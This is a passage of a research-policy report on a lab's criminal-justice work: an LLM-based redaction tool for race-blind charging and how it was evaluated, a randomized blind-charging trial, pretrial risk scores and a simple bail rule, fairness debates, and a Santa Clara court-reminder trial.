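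In a separate request, GPT-4.1 replaces race-related information with bracketed labels. It removes everything the state requires, as well as hair and eye color, hairstyles, addresses, neighborhoods, businesses and landmarks. Because some reports are too long for one request and some cases have several reports, the program keeps a running list of the people it has labeled, so that "[Victim 3]" refers to the same person throughout.

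Finally, the program compares the result with the original, because language models sometimes invent or reword text. If more than 10% of the characters have changed, apart from the intended redactions, it rejects the output and tries again. The developers found that a much stricter limit rejected good redactions over trivial changes, such as "an" becoming "a" before a label. But a 10% limit could miss a short but important invented detail. The prosecutor later reads the original report, which guards against such errors.

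### Testing bc2

The most thorough evaluation of bc2 comes from its own developers. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) examines whether the program removes the information it should and whether doing so hides race. The researchers collected 4,879 police reports from 239 jurisdictions in 42 states through public records requests.

For the first question they used 1,067 reports with narratives of at least 250 words and no sign that an agency had already blacked anything out. A newer model, GPT-5.5, searched each redacted narrative for anything bc2 had missed, and a single miss counted as a failure for the whole narrative. It found that 3.3% of narratives still contained information that California requires prosecutors to remove, and 6.7% still contained something bc2 targets, including locations. An earlier version had failed on 30.0%, partly because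 it did not consistently recognize abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black male. The developers found such errors during the tests and rewrote the instructions to the model.

Walia and colleagues found and fixed these errors on the same reports they used for the final score, so bc2 will probably do somewhat worse on new ones, as they acknowledge. The human check on GPT-5.5's judgments was also limited. A reviewer read 103 reports, and only 25 of them had narratives of 250 words or more. GPT-5.5 was often too strict, though, flagging details that bc2 is designed to leave in, such as a person's height or the name of a county.

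bc2 left at least one name in 2.1% of narratives. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a general tool for removing personal information, did so in 66.6%, and bc1 without local tailoring did so in 95.5%.

According to their own records, prosecutors completed blind reviews of at least 119,030 cases with bc2 in 2025, about half of them in Los Angeles. Walia and colleagues report that offices found incomplete redaction in 0.698% of the reports the program processed. The office-by-office counts yield that figure only if the denominator includes Los Angeles's 93,091 referrals, but Los Angeles gave no breakdown of its failed reviews. Without Los Angeles, the rate is about 1.6%. Both rates exclude any incomplete redactions that prosecutors did not notice or report.

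Missed redactions were a lesser obstacle to blind review. Outside Los Angeles, prosecutors reported about 8,000 cases in which they could not carry out the review, excluding software errors and ineligible cases. In nearly half of these, they already knew about the case or had seen identifying information.

### How much race remains

A perfectly redacted report can still reveal a person's race. To measure this, the researchers took 1,445 reports, each with a single arrested person whose race was on record. A language model, grok-4.3, searched the reports for clues such as names, addresses, clothing, religion and cars, and scored how strongly each suggested that the person was not white. The researchers then trained statistical models to predict race from these scores, leaving out the clues that each redaction standard would remove.

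They calculated the AUC within each county and averaged the results, because a prosecutor always knows which county a case comes from. With all the clues, the AUC was 0.821. It fell to 0.702 without the clues that California requires prosecutors to remove, and to 0.627 without those that bc2 removes. A baseline model, which used little beyond the county's demographics and the alleged offense, scored 0.529.

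The signal that the state's rules leave in place is the distance from 0.702 down to that baseline. The share of it that bc2 removes is

$$\frac{0.702-0.627}{0.702-0.529}=\frac{0.075}{0.173}\approx 43\%.$$

By the same measure, the state's rules remove about 41% of the signal in the unredacted reports, and bc2 removes about 66%. The researchers therefore suggest that California add locations and more physical descriptions to its list. The finding that bc2 removes more is convincing, since an address is an obvious clue to race in a segregated city. The exact percentages are much less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the baseline alone runs from 0.501 to 0.587.

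The researchers also calculated these scores under ideal conditions. They deleted whole categories of clues from a dataset, as though redaction never failed, and no prosecutor tried to guess anyone's race. Some clues have to stay in the reports. If a report quotes a victim speaking African American Vernacular English, for instance, rewriting the quote would alter the evidence.

### Is charging biased in the first place?

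Blind charging is only worthwhile if race affects charging decisions, and the evidence on that is mixed. The strongest evidence of bias in the literature that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues review is a study by Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi, who followed 36,659 people through the federal courts. They traced much of the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences to prosecutors' initial choice of charges, especially charges with mandatory minimum sentences. California's blind stage would not affect that choice, because prosecutors decide only whether to charge at that stage and pick the specific charges later, with access to the full file.

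Other studies have found little or no evidence of bias. John MacDonald and Steven Raphael found little evidence of bias in San Francisco's charging decisions. In *Race and Class* (2019), Robertson, Baughman and Wright gave 467 prosecutors across the country case descriptions that differed in the defendant's race and social class, and detected no effect of either on the prosecutors' decisions.

However, prosecutors may weigh an invented case differently from a stack of real ones. The Daily Journal's *Guide for race-blind charging decisions suggests 2 steps, AI use* reports that, according to California's guidelines, implicit bias is most likely when prosecutors make "a high volume of quick decisions". Christopher Robertson still favors blinding because he thinks race is often irrelevant once the police have made an arrest, the University of Arizona reported in *Prosecutors' race, class bias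 may not drive criminal justice disparities* (2020).

### Other objections

Blinding can also backfire. In a county where most suspects come from one disadvantaged group, prosecutors may assume that every suspect in a redacted report does too. Walia and colleagues warn that prosecutors might then treat everyone equally but worse.

A related worry is that prosecutors will lose empathy for people they know only as "[Suspect 1]". In the first pilot, they favored charging in 68% of cases at the blind stage but charged only 57% in the end. The drop fits this worry, but prosecutors may also have expected the full file to contain more incriminating evidence than it did. Or they may have leaned toward "charge" when unsure, to avoid having to explain a later switch from dismissal to charging.

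Other critics accept that blinding works but object that it solves too small a problem. Prosecutors inherit disparities from policing, including those in traffic stops. The American Society of Criminology (2026) describes a study of two prosecutors' offices that became more lenient under new leadership. Both did so about equally for all racial groups, and the study concluded that race-neutral reforms may not do much about inequality. Law360 noted that blinding might even hinder other reforms if they depend on prosecutors recognizing racial disparities.

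Blind charging also creates extra work. The city of Sacramento, which redacts by hand, estimates that it takes two of its attorneys an additional 20 hours a week in total, and its secretaries 38 hours a month. Santa Clara County gets bc2 for free but put its labor and vendor costs at $2.0 million for the 2024–25 fiscal year. These two governments and Sutter County asked the state to reimburse them and estimated the statewide cost at $50 million. They had an incentive to estimate high, but the Commission on State Mandates approved their claim 6–0 in August 2026. Three months later, the rules for paying it were still only proposed.

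### The randomized trial

The lab designed a randomized trial to test whether blind charging changes decisions. The trial's registration, *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023), gives a planned sample of 49,000 cases at five sites, with 34,380 going to blind review and 14,620 to ordinary review. Arnold Ventures lists participating prosecutors' offices in Missouri, Washington and California.

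The main outcome is whether blind review narrows the difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic arrestees and everyone else. The registered plan tests this with a model of the form

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1 r+\beta_2 b+\beta_3 rb,$$

where $P$ is the probability of a charge, $r$ is 1 for Black and Hispanic arrestees and 0 for others, and $b$ is 1 under blind review and 0 otherwise. If Black and Hispanic arrestees face higher charging rates under ordinary review, a negative $\beta_3$ means that blinding reduces the gap. The researchers also planned to measure whether blinding changes charging rates overall, which bears on the worry about empathy, and how much time it takes.

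The trial is large but may miss a modest effect. The researchers assumed that prosecutors charge Black and Hispanic arrestees 2.75 percentage points more often than white ones, and that blinding removes 90% of this gap. In simulations based on those assumptions, they detected the effect 81% of the time. If the true gap is smaller, as it may have been in San Francisco, a finding of no effect could mean that the prosecutors were not biased, that blinding does not work, or that the trial was too small.

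In September 2026, Walia and colleagues wrote that the trial had recently concluded and that its findings might complicate their own. As of early December 2026, the lab does not appear to have published the results.

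## Court reminders and pretrial risk assessment

People awaiting trial can end up in jail because they missed a court date, or because a judge expects them to miss one. Fishbane (2020) calculated in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* that about 100,000 people in New York City missed court for low-level offenses in 2015, roughly 40% of those with a date. In many American jurisdictions, arrests on bench warrants make up 14% to 30% of jail bookings.

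The lab has worked on text reminders about court dates and on risk scores, which could help judges release more of the people who are likely to return to court.

### Building a risk score

To build a pretrial risk score, a statistician starts with records of past defendants whom judges released. The records list what the court knew at the time, such as age, charges and earlier missed dates, and whether the defendant later missed court or was rearrested. A regression finds the weights that best predict the outcome from those facts, and a new defendant's score is the weighted sum. To turn the score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold. The threshold cannot be determined from the data, because it depends on how many missed court dates must be prevented to justify keeping one person in jail.

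In practice, the score is usually advisory. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a randomized trial in Utah of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool. Judges always had the charges, a police affidavit and any criminal history they chose to look up, and in randomly selected cases they also had the score. The hope behind such tools, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), is that judges who can better assess the risks will make better decisions.

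### A two-question rule for bail

In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (2017), Jung, Concannon, Goel and colleagues estimated how much better judges could do. They studied 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large urban prosecutor's office between 2010 and 2015. Judges there could legally consider whether a defendant would return to court, but not whether he was dangerous. They released 69% of defendants without bail. Of these, 15% missed a court date, compared with 13% of all defendants, including those who had to post bail.

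The researchers' method has three steps: select a few features, fit a regression, and round the weights so that a person can add them up mentally. For bail they chose just two features, age and earlier missed court dates, because both were already known to predict attendance. If $\beta_j$ is the regression's weight for feature $j$, the points for that feature are

$$w_j=\text{round}\left(\frac{10\,\beta_j}{\max_i|\beta_i|}\right).$$

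| Age | Points | Earlier missed dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or older | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

For example, a 23-year-old who has missed court once scores 6 + 6 = 12, and a 40-year-old with the same record scores 2 + 6 = 8. If judges release everyone who scores below 10.5, the 40-year-old is released and the 23-year-old has to post bail.

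Jung and colleagues estimated that this rule would release 84% of defendants without bail, while the share who miss court would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A random forest, a far more complex model that used 64 features, did almost no better. The judges did worse partly because they were inconsistent. Some released more than 90% of defendants and others about half, although they saw similar cases. Judges released young defendants who had missed four or more court dates about as often as older defendants who had missed one.

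These figures are estimates, and no judge tried the rule. Nobody knows how the defendants who had to post bail would have behaved if judges had released them without it, so the researchers predicted it from the records of similar defendants. That works only if judges had no important information that the records lack. To test this, they imagined a hidden trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release and could double or halve the odds of missing court. Their estimates typically moved by about half a percentage point, and by about one point when they tripled the odds instead. Those errors are small, but larger than the 0.3-point rise they predicted. Jung and colleagues also overstated the result when they wrote that judges could "detain" half as many defendants. The rule halves the number who must post bail, and 45% of defendants with bail set eventually got out anyway.

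The method also held up outside the courts. On 22 public datasets, rules with at most five features and whole-number weights from −3 to 3 had an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.92 for random forests. Jung and colleagues explain the small loss by treating the rounding and the missing features as random noise added to a good score. If the noise has $\gamma$ times the variance that the scores have within each outcome group, and the scores follow normal distributions, an AUC of $A$ falls to

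$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A)}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\gamma$ at 0.25, an AUC of 0.90 falls only to 0.87. With $\gamma$ at 1, it falls to 0.82.

### Do algorithms predict better than people?

In a 2018 study, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 400 people online to read short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would commit another crime within two years. Participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a risk tool many courts use. The small difference seemed to undercut the case for risk scores.

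Lin, Jung, Goel and colleagues (2020) replied in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* with a series of experiments involving 645 participants. They first repeated the original experiment and got nearly the same result, with 64% accuracy for people and 65% for COMPAS. But they suspected that its design had made the task unusually easy for people by giving them conditions that judges rarely have. Participants saw only five facts about each defendant, all of them relevant, and learned after every guess whether they were right. Nearly half the defendants had been rearrested, so someone who guessed "yes" half the time was close to the true rate.

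When Lin and colleagues asked about violent crime, for which only 11% of defendants had been rearrested, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, because they kept overestimating the risk even though the researchers had told them the true rate. COMPAS was no more accurate than simply predicting that no defendant would be rearrested for a violent crime.

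Rankings are more informative. In one dataset, 9% of people later returned to prison. Participants saw ten additional facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. The half they ranked as riskier contained 58% of the people who returned, little better than the 50% expected from chance. The riskier half contained 74% when an existing tool did the ranking and 80% when the researchers' own model did. The extra facts improved the model's rankings, but participants made little use of them.

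This result counters Dressel and Farid's findings on prediction, at least for laypeople. The participants were not judges, and they never met a defendant. Jung and colleagues' bail study is better evidence about judges, but it depends on estimates of what would have happened under different bail decisions.

### Objections to risk scores

More than 100 civil rights and community groups opposed pretrial risk assessment tools in a 2018 joint statement, and one of their main concerns was the data. In the Utah trial, a "new crime" meant an arrest or citation, and a "failure to appear" meant that a court had issued a bench warrant. Both measures depend on the actions of officials as well as defendants. If police search Black drivers on less evidence, as the lab's study of traffic stops suggests, they will also arrest them more often for the same conduct. A model trained on those arrests will overstate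 Black defendants' risk, and more data of the same kind won't correct the error. Records of missed court dates are probably less distorted, but judges can still excuse one absence and issue a warrant for another.

Critics also object to how courts use accurate predictions. Defendants awaiting trial are legally innocent, and a high score gives judges a seemingly scientific reason to jail them for what people with similar records did. The score also doesn't distinguish a defendant who plans to flee from one who will mix up the date and might appear if sent a text reminder.

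A score can also miss facts that matter. The two-question bail rule gives six points for a missed court date even if the defendant was in the hospital. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that judges should make more individual decisions where an algorithm can't readily get relevant information, including morally relevant information. It also describes a 2001 study in which Dhami and Ayton reproduced British judges' bail decisions with simple rules based on a few cues. The alternative to a simple, tested rule may therefore often be another simple rule that nobody has written down.

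### Judging a tool by its consequences

The best-known technical objection is that risk assessment tools have different error rates for different groups. ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants, and many researchers responded by designing algorithms with equal error rates across groups. Goel and his co-authors think this is the wrong goal. Infra-marginality affects error rates just as it affects search success rates, so to equalize them, a court might have to release people in one group and jail people with the same risk in another.

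Ignoring group differences can also do harm. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that leaves out sex overestimates women's risk and may keep more of them in jail. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) propose that policymakers decide which outcomes they value, then look for the policy that best achieves them.

Their example is a public defender with a limited budget for rides to court. The obvious plan is to give rides to the clients whose attendance would improve most per dollar. But in Santa Clara County, California, Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the main courthouse, so their rides cost more. Using data on 22,283 cases, the researchers estimated that a defender following this plan with an $80,000 budget would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. They assumed that rides cost $5 a mile and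 that everyone who got a ride would attend.

A policymaker who dislikes that gap can put a price on it. In simplified form, the researchers choose the policy that maximizes

$$U=\bar r-\sum_g\lambda_g\,|\bar c_g-\bar c|,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average value of the outcomes, such as attendance, $\bar c_g$ is average spending per client in group $g$, and $\bar c$ is average spending on all clients. The weight $\lambda_g$ expresses how much attendance the policymaker would give up for more equal spending. If it is zero, only the outcomes count.

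The researchers asked 136 Americans to divide rides to court between Black and white residents of an imaginary county where Black residents lived farther away. Most would accept somewhat lower attendance to give Black residents more rides. On average, Democrats and Republicans both gave Black residents about half the rides, but opinions within each party varied widely.

The researchers then simulated a program that learned whom to help, shifting money toward clients who seemed to benefit. It did better than a conventional randomized trial, which keeps spending on people who gain little. One version spent $3.36 less per Vietnamese client than the $5 average when it ignored spending differences between groups, and $2.21 less when it gave modest weight to equal spending. American law may forbid an agency from using race this way.

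Unlike a rule about error rates, the approach makes the trade-off explicit. But somebody has to set the weights, and the people a policy affects may disagree with the choice. Biased arrest data can also still distort the results, because estimates of a policy's consequences come from the same records. The approach is harder to accept for jail than for rides, because a defendant who loses out is locked up rather than left to find another way to court, and many people think that needs a better justification than a good average outcome.

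### The Santa Clara reminder trial

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025), in *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates*, tested whether text reminders keep people out of jail. They randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the Santa Clara County Public Defender's Office, all with a cellphone number on file, to two groups. One group of 2,898 received texts in English, Spanish or Vietnamese seven days, three days and one day before each court date, while the other 2,811 clients received none. The texts gave the time and place and asked the client to reply "yes". Clients who had not replied by the last day got a warning that the judge might issue a warrant for their arrest.

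| | No texts | Texts | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant at first court date | 12.1% | 9.7% | 2.5 points (0.9 to 4.1) |
| Any warrant during the trial | 20.7% | 17.6% | 3.1 points (1.1 to 5.1) |
| Jailed for a missed date | 6.6% | 5.2% | 1.4 points (0.2 to 2.6) |

Based on the rounded rates, the office had to text about $1/0.024\approx 42$ clients to prevent one warrant at the first court date (40 using the unrounded difference), and about $1/0.014\approx 71$ to keep one person out of jail. At about 60 cents per defendant per case, texting 71 clients cost roughly $43, excluding software and staff. The jail figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 38 to 500 clients.

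The true effect on jailing could be somewhat larger than the trial found. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues explain in the supplement to an earlier draft that first-phase clients assigned to get no texts began receiving them when that phase ended in September 2022, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups. However, the original preregistration described a comparison of two message versions, rather than a comparison between texts and no texts. The researchers dropped that comparison because the messages differed in too many ways, including length. This change matters little for the result on warrants, which is strong, but it matters more for the result on jailing, because its confidence interval only just excludes zero.

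Clients who confirmed that they would attend received warrants 2.9% of the time, compared with 16.8% for those who did not confirm. This difference does not show that confirming helps, because people who answer texts from their lawyer's office are probably more likely to attend anyway.

### Why earlier results were mixed

Court reminders improved attendance in 11 of 12 studies in a review cited by Pew Charitable Trusts (2025). The evidence on automated texts was less consistent. Fishbane and colleagues' trial of about 20,000 New Yorkers found that texts cut missed court dates by 26%. Emanuel and Ho's trial of more than 30,000 defendants in a mid-sized metropolitan area found a 39% reduction, but no significant effect on jail bookings. Three other trials found no statistically significant effect on attendance or warrants, and in one, the texted group had slightly more warrants.

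That trial had only 946 defendants, and 22.5% of those who weren't sent texts received warrants. If the defendants were split into two equal groups, the difference in warrant rates would have a standard error of about 2.7 points. A reduction of one fifth, as in Santa Clara, would be 4.5 points, too small to detect reliably. The two trials with clear effects on attendance were limited to misdemeanors and municipal violations, whereas Santa Clara's included felonies and found similar effects for felonies and misdemeanors.

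Santa Clara's result may not hold elsewhere. Its public defenders already got most clients to court, so there may be more room for improvement in other places. About a third of the office's clients had no cellphone number on file and could not take part. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, points out in its account of a study in rural Shasta County, California, that earlier trials took place in cities and generally left out people without an address. The effect on jailing also depends on local judges and police. In Santa Clara, only half of the clients with a bench warrant went to jail within two years of the missed court date.

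### Why people still miss court

More than one in six clients who got texts still received a warrant at some point during the trial. Many had to attend several hearings, which gave them more chances to miss one. Reminders also don't provide transportation, child care or time off work. In *Could technology help reduce pretrial incarceration?* (Brown, 2023), Sarah McCarthy, a lawyer in the public defender's office, says many clients also struggle with homelessness, addiction or mental illness.

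The lab first tried offering free Lyft rides by text, but many clients took the offers for spam. It then offered a gift card for lunch and a choice of a gas card, transit tokens or a parking voucher, all before the court date so that nobody had to pay and wait for a refund. Another experiment compares texts that warn about jail with texts that present the public defender as an ally. The office's lawyers and staff were split almost evenly on which would work better. Early results favored the warning, Brown reported, but it was too soon to be sure. As of early December 2026, the lab does not appear to have published final results from either experiment.

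Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also suggest that courts issue warrants only when someone clearly refuses to cooperate. They expect reminders alone to have little effect on the total jail population, because people jailed for missing court usually have shorter stays than others. If more courts adopt reminders, risk scores will need updating. Many were built from the records of people who got no reminders, so they may overestimate the risk for people who get them.

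### Adoption

A Pew survey in late 2024 found that 18 states and Washington, D.C., had statewide reminder programs and 19 states had none, according to Route Fifty's *Text reminders for court hearings can help boost justice system efficiency* (2025). Starting a program cost between $35,000 and $600,000 in the four states that gave figures. In March 2026 the advocacy group Texas Appleseed cited the Santa Clara trial in *A Gentle Nudge*, which urges Texas courts to join the state's free-standing reminder program.

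Reminders have also become part of the debate over cash bail. In an August 2025 executive order, President Trump threatened to cut federal funding to places that had eliminated cash bail. Stotler (2025), in *A Simple Reminder Can Prevent Missed Court Dates*, responded that reminders bring people back to court, while there is little evidence that cash bail does. The Santa Clara trial supports the claim about reminders, but it did not compare them with bail.

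A reminder program's effect depends heavily on how people enroll. Colorado's rate of missed hearings fell by 30% after the state began enrolling people automatically in 2022, though other changes may have contributed. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Investments in Text Reminders Bring State Courts Big Gains* (2026) reports that 90% of people with eligible cases receive reminders in Arizona, which also enrolls them automatically. Route Fifty had earlier reported 72% for Arizona. In Pennsylvania, where people have to sign up themselves, 2% had done so.
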